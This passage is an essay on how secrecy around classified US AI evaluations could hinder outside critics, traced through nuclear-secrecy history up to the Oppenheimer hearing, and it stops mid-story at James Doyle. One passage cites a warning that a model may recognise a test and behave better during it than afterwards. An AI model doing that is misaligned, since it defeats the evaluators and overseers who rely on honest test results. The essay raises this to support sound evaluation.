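# How classifying frontier AI work could silence independent technical critics

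## What official secrecy covers and what outside critics need

Official secrecy is a government's power to decide who may see information and to punish people who share it without permission. It has shaped the public debate about nuclear weapons in the United States since 1946, because much of the information scientists would need to check official claims was secret. The same problem is now arising with artificial intelligence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, directs federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. If a flawed test rated a powerful new model as a mediocre hacker, it is unclear who outside the government and the company that built the model could point out the flaw.

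The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch mistakes.

### What it takes to judge a test

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. A company trains a model by adjusting an enormous list of numbers, called weights, until the model gets good at its tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and try to strip out its safeguards. Most frontier companies therefore keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send questions and receive answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights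 anyone may download.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model a replica of a company's network and count how often it breaks in.

The resulting scores are easy to misread. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what exactly is being claimed, what the testers measured, and what evidence connects the measurement to the claim. For example, a test of twenty puzzles from a student hacking contest would be weak evidence that a model could not damage a power grid. But an outsider can see that only by knowing what the puzzles were, how long the model had, what tools it could use, how many attempts it got and how the testers scored them.

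Access to a model's answers is sometimes not enough. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. It wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Outsiders can do a great deal when they have access to the material. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four kinds of testing suited to such models and found that only one family had received all four, while most had received none. Classification could silence this kind of criticism, which relied on developers having left a public record.

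Independent technical critics were already short of evidence before any government classified frontier AI work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often give external evaluators limited access, information and time. Some outside evaluators are also not fully independent, because they lack the expertise to check a claim or answer to the body making it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Any account of how classification affects AI's critics has to separate its effects from those of existing commercial confidentiality.

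### How ordinary classification works

Most secret information in the United States is secret because an official decided that it should be, under rules set by the president. Barack Obama signed the current rules, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. They were still in force when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system, published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

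Information can be classified only if four conditions hold. The person classifying it must have the authority to do so, which 1,661 officials had in the 2024 fiscal year. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". And the official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret.

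A hacking test that the NSA designs and runs clearly meets these conditions, but a company's private test of its own model does not if the company does the work for itself and the government does not control the results.

Those 1,661 officials make only a small share of classification decisions. Anyone who summarises or quotes a classified document has to carry its markings over to the new one, a step called derivative classification. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021) reports 53,425 original decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones for 2015, or nearly a thousand derivative decisions for each original one. If an official classified the result of one AI test, every memo that mentions the result could become classified too.

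The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. This matters to critics because, on paper, the government may not classify an AI test to hide that it was badly done. Where there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the order says the information should stay unclassified.

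In practice, the ban is hard for an outsider to use. It applies to an official's purpose, so an official who classifies a sloppy test because it describes real weaknesses in software has obeyed the rule, even if classification also hides the sloppiness. The order encourages challenges to improper classification, but only from "authorized holders", who are already allowed to see the material. Outsiders can ask an agency to review a document for release or complain to the oversight office, but they must do so without knowing what the document contains. The rule about significant doubt creates no right that a court could enforce.

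The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts classified ones. According to *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the exemption covers only documents that are "in fact properly classified", so a requester can challenge the classification in court, but must do so without seeing the document. An agency may even classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision.

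There is decent evidence that officials classify too much. In 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and found eight deficient; three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, argues that excessive secrecy keeps the public from learning whether government conduct is lawful or effective. The deficient guides show that the system classifies information carelessly, but they don't prove that officials use secrecy to escape criticism.

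Unlike other information, data about making atomic weapons and nuclear fuel is Restricted Data from the moment somebody produces it, under a law dating from 1946. No official has to classify it, and the government need not own it. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, Quist calls this "born classified" (or "born secret") principle unique to nuclear information. A private citizen could in theory work out Restricted Data at home and then have no right to keep it. An independent AI researcher who finds a flaw in a model on her own is much safer under ordinary classification, because the government has no right to classify her finding.

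### Clearances

A security clearance is official permission for a named person to see classified information, but it does not give access to all such information. Under the 2009 White House order, a reader needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. An agency can therefore show a file to a cleared scientist it has hired to improve a test and refuse it to an equally cleared scientist who wants to criticise the test. The order allows exceptions to the need-to-know rule for historians and for some former senior officials.

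The government can withdraw access to classified information after granting it. The U.S. Code provides that people receive the reasons and a chance to respond to the adverse information before an agency makes a final decision to deny or end their access. But the head of the agency may skip those steps after determining that they would be inconsistent with national security. People whose work is mostly classified can lose their jobs if they lose their clearances.

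### Five ways secrecy can weaken a critic

The examples below all concern one invented government test, in which a new model failed to break into any of forty practice networks.

The most obvious effect of secrecy is to withhold evidence. Suppose a university researcher suspects that testers cut off each attempt after ten minutes, far too soon for the model to make progress. She could find out in an afternoon by reading the logs, but she isn't allowed to see them. Agencies can withhold evidence without classifying it. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relays an account, based on unnamed sources, that officials told a government evaluator to stop publishing its findings about leading models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration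 declined in autumn 2026 to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Secrecy can also restrict what critics publish, especially those who know the most. If one of the testers leaves the government and writes an article about the ten-minute limit, his nondisclosure agreement obliges him to submit it to officials first, a step called prepublication review. They might keep it for five months and strike out the paragraph with the numbers, and by then the model is on sale. Such a delay need not be deliberate, since agencies reported to the Information Security Oversight Office that they had the equivalent of only 58 full-time staff on these reviews in 2024. The order's procedure for challenging a classification does not cover texts submitted for prepublication review.

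Critics may also stay silent because they fear losing a clearance, a job or a grant. Suppose a professor with a clearance and a defence contract drafts a letter to Congress about the test. A programme officer calls to mention that her contract is up for renewal in the spring, and she decides not to send the letter, even though nobody has forbidden it.

Insiders may stop talking even about things they are free to discuss. An engineer at the company used to explain to outside researchers, legally and in general terms, how hacking tests work. After the government classifies its own test, he can no longer tell which general statements are safe, and a company lawyer advises him to say nothing. The lawyer has reason to be cautious, because officials can classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new.

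Secrecy also lets officials answer criticism with claims that no outsider can check. At a Senate hearing, the university researcher shows a recording of the model breaking into a replica network in two hours. An official replies that classified results give a different picture. He may well be right, and the senators can ask for a closed briefing, but the researcher and the people watching cannot. If officials refuse to answer, a critic may be just as unable to find out whether she is right. When physicists outside the weapons programme began publishing on the bomb in the 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear information, could neither correct nor approve their work without revealing something secret. Shapin notes that its standard response to private writing became "no comment".

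### The case for keeping some details secret

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953 that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy". Shapin, who quotes him, adds that elected governments have nonetheless always kept some things from their citizens. The best reason for this secrecy is that some details help an attacker far more than they help a critic.

Quist describes a case from 1940, when scientists in the United States were voluntarily withholding certain results and the government had declined to get involved. One unpublished paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The result indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water instead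 and never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American figure, which is a reasonable guess. It is uncomfortable that publication would have helped the Germans in the way it is supposed to help everybody, by correcting a mistake.

An AI test could produce results that are dangerous to publish. If a model finds unrepaired security holes in widely used software, a criminal could use a list of them the same day. A criminal could also use the exact wording that got the model past its safeguards. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on them, and the next round of scores would then mean little.

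A critic can usually assess an evaluation without the details that would help an attacker. She could learn most of what she wants to know from the time limit, the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring method, which would seldom help an attacker much. Under the 2009 White House order, when only a small part of a document is secret, officials should if practicable move that part into a classified annex and leave the rest open. This will not always work. A detailed account of a test's design could reveal which attacks the government fears most, and Congress tried in 1946 to separate basic nuclear science from sensitive technique but could not work out where to divide them. Still, the risk of harm justifies withholding only particular details, unless somebody has tried to separate them from the rest of the evaluation and failed.

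### Why silence is hard to measure

The claim that secrecy silenced someone is a causal one. It requires a person who had a criticism to make, an official act or a believable threat, and a criticism that then came out late, weaker or not at all. It also requires ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as the person changing their mind, losing interest or running out of money.

Some records come close to meeting that standard: a letter demanding deletions, a court order, copies of a manuscript from before and after review, or a clearance revocation that cites something the holder wrote. A critic's recollection thirty years later is weaker evidence but still useful. A survey can provide evidence that researchers feel nervous, which may point to lost criticism, but it cannot show how much was lost or whether it would have been any good.

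The existing records are skewed. Secrecy systems preserve their own paperwork, as Shapin observes, and historians eventually read some of it. A censored article may therefore survive in a file with the censor's notes, but an article that a physicist decided not to begin leaves no file. The best-known cases also tend to involve people whom secrecy failed to silence and who fought back in public. A quiet field is weak evidence either way, because its experts may be afraid to speak or may have no complaint. It helps somewhat to compare what the same people published before and after a rule changed, or to compare a subject that outsiders can measure for themselves with one that they cannot.

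Classified records also reach the public late. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, was still pressing for the release of seventeen interview transcripts from the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the inquiry itself had wanted opened. If an official cannot settle on an earlier date, ordinary classification lasts ten years by default and can last twenty-five. On that timetable, records of AI tests classified in 2026 would be due for release between 2036 and 2051.

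## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the burned issue of Scientific American

American physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any official asked them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within a few months many physicists realised that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, wanted his colleagues to hold back their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Under the plan Quist describes, physicists would still submit their papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them.

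The plan failed in 1939, partly because of poor communication with the leading French laboratory and partly because some American physicists saw no need for it. The government was not involved, and in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that read papers on fission before publication and shared the sensitive ones with only a few researchers. According to a review in Inference (2021), the discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details were not published until after the war.

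A Soviet specialist noticed that American journals printed few articles on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

The physicists could leave this arrangement whenever they liked, and they expected to publish eventually. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946, was compulsory and had no end date.

### From "dissemination" to "control"

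The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, kept even its own existence secret. Some of its scientists later founded the Federation of American Scientists and argued that there was "no secret to be kept". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they reasoned that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, so secrecy would slow them only slightly while greatly harming American science.

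As introduced in December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon's bill would have let basic science circulate freely, as scientists wanted. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), could restrict only technical information, and only within the limits of existing espionage law. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced what happened next in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

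Over almost four months of hearings and closed sessions, the senators moved towards controlling information. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told them that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone passing on military information that private persons had discovered or developed. The senators also gave up trying to separate science from technique. Meanwhile, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, leaked the Canadian story, and that without the leak the category of Restricted Data might never have existed. That may overstate the leak's effect, since the gap Patterson described and the difficulty of separating science from technique would have remained.

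In April 1946 the committee changed the title of the bill's information section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The House of Representatives was even more hostile. Conservatives there called the bill a plot to give the secret to the Soviet Union, and the bill survived one crucial vote by a margin of nine. It became law on August 1, 1946.

The Act defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on making fissionable material or generating power from it. It exempted only data that the AEC decided people could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Someone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Someone who meant no harm could still commit a crime by passing on data with "reason to believe" that it would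 hurt the United States or help a foreign country.

### How the rule could reach someone who had never seen a secret

Suppose that in 1947 a chemist who has never worked for the government reads some prewar journals and calculates how much uranium a bomb needs. Her figure fits the Act's definition of restricted data because it concerns the manufacture of atomic weapons. The definition covers "all data" on that subject, with no exception for data that a private person produces, and it applies without any decision by an official. She can legally do the calculation, but she may break the law by showing it to a colleague who has no clearance if she has reason to believe that the figure would help another country. A George Washington Law Review article reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations suggested that even confirming what a foreign government already knew might count as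 help.

Lawyers argued for decades about whether Congress had meant to go this far. Attorney General Tom Clark wrote in 1947 that there was "considerable indication" that it had. He suggested adding a few words to remove any doubt, but Congress never did. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, told the AEC that he would have expected Congress to mention such a drastic step. He noted that the Act's detailed controls mostly concerned contractors, licensees and people who received data through activities the Act authorised. Two years later the New York City Bar Association, which described such data as "born secret", called the AEC's argument "fragile support" for limiting private rights and added that the limits would be unconstitutional anyway.

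The AEC had the stronger argument on the wording of the definition. There is little evidence that Congress intended the result, and Patterson's remark about private discoveries is some of the strongest.

For years the AEC avoided finding out who was right. It kept sensitive research under contracts and access agreements, so the people who produced Restricted Data had usually already promised to protect it. In the 1960s, private companies became interested in gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for bombs, and the AEC's staff considered forbidding private people to share or receive such information. Hewlett found that they dropped the idea because it would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without due process or compensation.

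The rule still applies, though the AEC no longer exists. Under regulations from 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can determine that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, when the secretary applied the rule to a privately developed method of separating isotopes with lasers.

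### Getting information out again

Declassification began with Manhattan Project scientists, who proposed in November 1945 that expert reviewers check papers against written guides. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the task in 1947 and moved slowly. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Scientists still could not do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactor design.

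Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, mainly because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The definition of Restricted Data stayed nearly the same but now mentioned the "design" of weapons. The larger change was that the AEC could now declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk", which left room for judgement where the old wording had allowed almost no harm. The Act also required a continuous review of what could be released, and it added "public understanding" to the reasons for sharing information. A separate category, Formerly Restricted Data, covered the military use of weapons. Despite its name, this information stayed classified, but military staff could see it with ordinary military clearances.

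These changes helped companies more directly than critics. From 1955 a company could get a permit to see Restricted Data for its business if it accepted the AEC's security rules. A critic who wanted to publish benefited only from what the AEC declassified.

The AEC also kept information secret for reasons other than military danger. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, describes how officials covertly extended classification to information that might have an "adverse effect on the position of the commission". They used it to hide experiments in which scientists had injected patients with plutonium without their consent. A critic needed to know only that the experiments had happened, and that knowledge would not have helped anyone build a bomb.

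### The Philadelphia Story

In the autumn of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to figure out how the atomic bomb worked. Five of them taught there and four were graduate students. They had spent the war on radar and had no part in building the bomb, so they had never promised to keep its secrets. Under the physicist William Stephens, they gave seminars based on prewar journals and the Smyth report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project that the government had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. By design, none of them was an expert on the subject he or she presented.

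They turned their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. In one chapter they explained how to calculate how much material a bomb needs, then suggested compressing a uranium core from all sides by "implosion". Without knowing it, they had described in simple form the still-secret design of the Nagasaki bomb. People in the weapons programme treated even the word "implosion" as taboo.

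In the spring of 1946, before the Atomic Energy Act had passed, their publisher, McGraw-Hill, showed the manuscript to two outside readers, who warned that parts of it were probably classified. The group held a press conference to denounce scientific censorship, then agreed to send a copy to the War Department.

Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, immediately saw that officials could ask the authors to leave out everything about how a bomb is assembled, but that any more specific request would reveal which guess was right. Bradbury urged the War Department to state that the book did not involve the project's work and to make no further comment.

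Groves wanted the passage removed. In July his declassification chief, William Hutchinson, went to Philadelphia and accused the book's authors of having seen secret reports. He asked how else they could know how fast the government was making plutonium. Stephens replied that the figure came from the physicist Niels Bohr, whom the New York Times had quoted, and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. Hutchinson said that the War Department would write a letter clearing the book if they dropped the section, and that their publisher would get a letter of objection if they kept it. They dropped it and also asked Groves for a letter saying that they were under no suspicion, which he declined to send.

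The AEC inherited the affair in January 1947. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, had heard about the book over drinks at the university. He suspected that the authors had tested their guesses on former Los Alamos physicists, and called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Thirty or forty copies of the original manuscript and seminar notes were also in circulation, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of people who had them. When an FBI agent asked Stephens to write out the list from memory, he hesitated and asked what the AEC planned to do to the people on it.

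A second publisher was interested but wanted approval from the AEC, which refused it in February 1948. The book came out late that year without the section on bomb design, and apparently nobody reviewed it. Around the same time, Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a student, had to defend that work at a hearing on his security clearance.

This case of official pressure on outsiders is well documented because the surviving letters show what the authors wanted to publish, who demanded the cut, and how long the dispute lasted. The cut removed the best evidence for the authors' argument, since readers could no longer see that nine newcomers had worked out the idea behind the Nagasaki bomb.

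Groves had a serious reason for wanting the passage on implosion removed. It was correct, and Hutchinson explained that the War Department would rather potential enemies worked out implosion for themselves. But if a few radar researchers could work it out in one autumn, a determined foreign government probably could too. Wellerstein thinks the group ended up demonstrating "their own impotence in the face of state power". He adds that officials would probably have taken no action if the group had published without asking.

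### A decision behind closed doors

In the autumn of 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American officials began debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against building it in a secret report. President Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the work would go ahead.

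Scientists outside the government already understood the basic idea. In a radio discussion printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), the chemist Harrison Brown recalled talking about such reactions with colleagues at Oak Ridge and the University of Chicago during the war. But outsiders could not read the official advice and did not know how confident the government's experts were. Even after the announcement, the physicist Hans Bethe told listeners that the experts must think the bomb would probably work, since the government had decided to build it.

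Szilard wrote that scientists had been debating the question "behind closed doors" since October. Even after news began to leak, only one scientist commented publicly before Truman announced his decision. The others did not want to embarrass the administration. Szilard thought this "self-imposed silence" might have been a mistake.

Bethe opposed the bomb but drew the opposite lesson. In *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe (1950) argued that the government should have decided "in secret if at all", because the announcement told the Russians that Americans thought the bomb was feasible. He blamed the bomb's supporters, who had publicly pressured the President. If he and Szilard were both right, the public heard more from people who wanted the bomb than from scientists who had doubts about it.

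It is hard to say how much secrecy law contributed to this silence. Szilard attributed the silence to restraint, and scientists without a clearance were free to argue that the bomb would be immoral. But they could not answer the official experts without knowing what those experts had said.

The critics spoke up once it was too late to affect the decision. On February 4, Bethe and eleven other physicists called on the United States to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first. In the radio discussion on February 26, Szilard estimated that exploding about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, in bombs built to spread radioactive dust, could kill everyone on earth. David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as AEC chairman, complained that the speakers had offered the Russians ideas they might not have thought of. Szilard replied that neither the President nor the AEC had told Americans what the hydrogen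 bomb was or what defending against it would cost. He was determined to say whatever he could using published information.

### The burned copies

Bethe had headed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos and was now at Cornell University. Scientific American, which Gerard Piel and two colleagues had relaunched in 1948, planned four articles on the hydrogen bomb. In the first, published in March 1950, the physicist Louis Ridenour attacked the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy". Bethe's article was to follow in April.

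The historian Alfred McCoy told the story in Scientific American in 2020. The AEC had seen the article because Bethe had sent a draft to colleagues. By the time it telegraphed the magazine to stop publication, the presses had printed some of the issue. Piel asked which statements were the problem, and the AEC replied that any details could compromise national security. After a closed meeting, the AEC allowed the article to appear with some "ritual deletions".

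One of Piel's colleagues asked what to do with the 3,000 copies already printed. He suggested burning them, since somebody might piece shredded ones back together, and the AEC's security officers agreed. On March 20 an AEC agent named Alvin Ryan supervised the melting of four printing plates, according to another Scientific American article, and burned the copies.

Accounts differ on how much Bethe had to cut. Quist reports several sentences, while MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*, which draws on Bethe's FBI file, reports four technical paragraphs. Piel said the cuts included information that had already appeared in print, according to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that Scientific American's editors said they had not considered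 any of it secret.

The editors had an interest in saying so, but other evidence makes their claim plausible. In the version of the article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed in April, Bethe still explained that the bomb would fuse heavy forms of hydrogen and that an atomic bomb would have to set it off. He also wrote that some of these reactions were fast, and referred readers to the article Ridenour had published a month earlier. So at least some of the technical background was public before the AEC sent its telegram.

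The AEC's argument that insiders could confirm published ideas was stronger than its argument that the material was secret. Physics Today reported that the AEC had told its own scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb, because people might think it had approved their remarks. Suppose ten articles propose ten ways to set off a hydrogen bomb, and nine are wrong. A Soviet designer who reads them all learns little. If a former Los Alamos division head then repeats one of the ten, the designer knows which to try first, even though the idea had already been published.

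This risk is real, but the argument goes too far because it applies to anyone who has worked on secret projects, and most strongly to those who know most. If the AEC had applied it consistently, only people who could not tell whether they were right would have been free to discuss the technical side of the bomb.

Wellerstein points out that trying to censor a statement can also draw attention to it and, if the attempt fails, confirm what had been only a guess. The AEC therefore had a reason to destroy the early copies even if every deleted line was harmless, because readers could have compared the two versions and seen what had worried the agency.

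Piel feared that someone at the AEC would leak the affair to the anti-communist investigators in Congress, so he took the story to the New York Times, which ran it on the front page on April 1. He said that strict compliance with the AEC's policies would mean that "we could not teach physics". The AEC had censored Bethe, but the cuts were technical, and his moral and military case against the bomb got far more public attention than it would otherwise have had.

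The magazine had complied, so no court considered whether the AEC could have forced it to. Wellerstein finds no significant attempt by private authors to test the limits of Restricted Data in the 1950s and 1960s, and says few dared to. Fear may explain much of that. But the government also owned almost all the country's fissionable material for years after the war, and most nuclear research took place in AEC facilities, so most outsiders probably had little to publish. When a magazine finally refused to cooperate, in 1979, the government dropped its case before the appeals court could rule.

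## The Oppenheimer hearing of 1954 and the case of James Doyle at Los Alamos

Scientists inside the weapons programme could check official claims about the bomb, but only while the government let them see the evidence. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, lost that access on June 29, 1954, one day before his consulting contract with the Atomic Energy Commission was due to expire. His friend Isidor Rabi, another physicist, had already testified at his hearing that if you don't want a consultant's advice, "you don't consult him, period."

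### The advice and the charges

In October 1949, Oppenheimer and the AEC's other scientific advisers secretly and unanimously advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They had both technical and moral doubts. Nobody yet had a design that would work. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", and Rabi and Enrico Fermi called it "an evil thing considered in any light". President Truman overruled them. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951.

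By 1953 Oppenheimer was complaining in public about secrecy. In Foreign Affairs that July, he compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "two scorpions in a bottle" and argued that officials should tell Americans far more about the arms race. He knew the figures that would have supported his case, but he could not publish them because they were classified.

That November William Borden, until recently the chief aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets. On December 23 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a letter of charges, which historians usually count as twenty-four. All but one concerned his communist friends and relatives and what he had told security officers about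 them. The last concerned the hydrogen bomb, on which the government had asked for his advice in 1949. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb then, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had helped persuade other scientists not to work on it.

### A hearing with a secret file

A three-member board heard the case in private between April 12 and May 6, 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired it, and the other members were the industrialist Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. They spent the week before the hearing reading the FBI's file on Oppenheimer together with Roger Robb, the lawyer who would present the case against him.

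Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, never saw that file. Robb had obtained a clearance within days. Garrison at first decided to do without one, then changed his mind but did not get it in time, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. Meanwhile, the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and sent reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman.

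These advantages mattered most when Robb asked about 1943. That year Oppenheimer had told an army security officer that somebody had approached several people on the bomb project about passing information to the Soviet consulate. In fact a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had raised the idea with Oppenheimer himself, who rejected it. Oppenheimer had invented the rest and refused for months to name Chevalier. Robb had a transcript of the 1943 interview, which Oppenheimer did not know existed. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied, and when Robb asked him why, he answered, "Because I was an idiot."

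Oppenheimer had lied about attempted espionage while directing Los Alamos, which would worry any security officer. But the government had known about the episode for years, and the AEC had cleared him in 1947 after reviewing his file.

### Two votes and two sets of reasons

The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members found him loyal and good at keeping secrets. Gray and Morgan objected to his disregard for security rules and his lack of candour, but they also counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, calling it "sufficiently disturbing". They did not accept that he had urged other scientists to stay away from the project, but thought more might have joined if he had supported it enthusiastically. By that standard, an adviser who gave his honest opinion and then kept quiet could still be judged a security risk. Evans dissented, partly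 because the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer on much the same evidence seven years earlier.

The AEC then voted four to one against Oppenheimer and gave different reasons. Strauss and two other commissioners relied on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his associations. They cited his lies in 1943 and a dinner with Chevalier in Paris in December 1953, and said they were not judging his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray wrote separately that Oppenheimer was disloyal. Henry Smyth, who had written the Smyth report and was the commission's only scientist, voted for Oppenheimer, as the hearing board's only scientist had. Smyth dissented because he found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret.

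Los Alamos National Laboratory later said that the ruling had nothing to do with security violations, and attributed it to Oppenheimer's association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. That is too generous to him, because he did lie and the commissioners relied on his lies. But the lies do not explain why the AEC acted when it did, on old evidence, against a consultant whose contract was about to lapse. The AEC probably had a genuine security reason for its ruling and a political motive for acting on it.

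Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on December 16, 2022. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) calls the case "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In her order, Granholm noted historical evidence that the AEC's leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons, but she did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. The finding about procedure is solid, since anyone can compare the AEC's rules with the record, while the remark about motive is a reasonable historical judgement.

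### Whether other scientists grew more cautious

Oppenheimer could still legally speak in public after losing his clearance. He kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and lectured widely. But he said little about nuclear weapons policy, and in 1955 he did not sign the manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned about the hydrogen bomb. He may have been afraid, tired or unconvinced by the manifesto. If he had wanted to challenge the next weapons programme, he would have had to do so without the classified reports he used to read, and an official could have replied that his knowledge was out of date.

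Some people predicted that other scientists would draw back. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the board that no one should judge a man's fitness to serve by whether he had expressed strong opinions. "If you want to try that case, you can try me," he said. That June he warned in the New York Times Magazine against alienating scientists. Smyth left the AEC in the autumn. In 1955 the president of the University of Washington blocked an invitation for Oppenheimer to lecture, and several scientists boycotted a conference at the university in protest.

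Most of this shows that scientists were angry, not that they were silenced. Hundreds of Los Alamos employees signed a protest against the board's finding. NPR's *J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance was wrongly revoked, energy secretary says* (2022) reports that scientists lobbied for decades to clear Oppenheimer's name. Those who had defended him also kept their influence. Rabi remained chair of the AEC's advisory committee until 1956. Hans Bethe, who testified for Oppenheimer, later sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee and argued for a ban on nuclear tests. Some cleared advisers also went on to oppose weapons programmes in public. But many physicists shunned Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

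The mathematician John von Neumann, who had favoured the hydrogen bomb, also testified for Oppenheimer, and within a year he was an AEC commissioner. His promotion suggests that a scientist could safely defend Oppenheimer, but it doesn't show that a scientist could safely oppose a weapon.

All these people were famous, and the government needed them. The hearing may have had more effect on a young physicist with a left-wing cousin and a new clearance. Gray had assured witnesses that their testimony would be confidential, but in June 1954 the AEC published the transcript, which ran to almost a thousand pages. The young physicist could read in it how a lawyer might use private advice and old friendships against her. She might well have decided to keep her doubts about a weapon to herself, but she would have had no reason to record that decision. The hearing probably made some scientists more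 careful, but the surviving evidence is mainly warnings that it would.

### An article cleared, published and then classified

Senator Patrick Leahy welcomed the 2022 order, saying that the Oppenheimer hearing "would be resoundingly condemned today", according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Leahy on DOE's decision to vacate flawed 1954 decision*. In 2013, James Doyle, an analyst at Oppenheimer's old laboratory, Los Alamos, had lost access to some secrets without a hearing.

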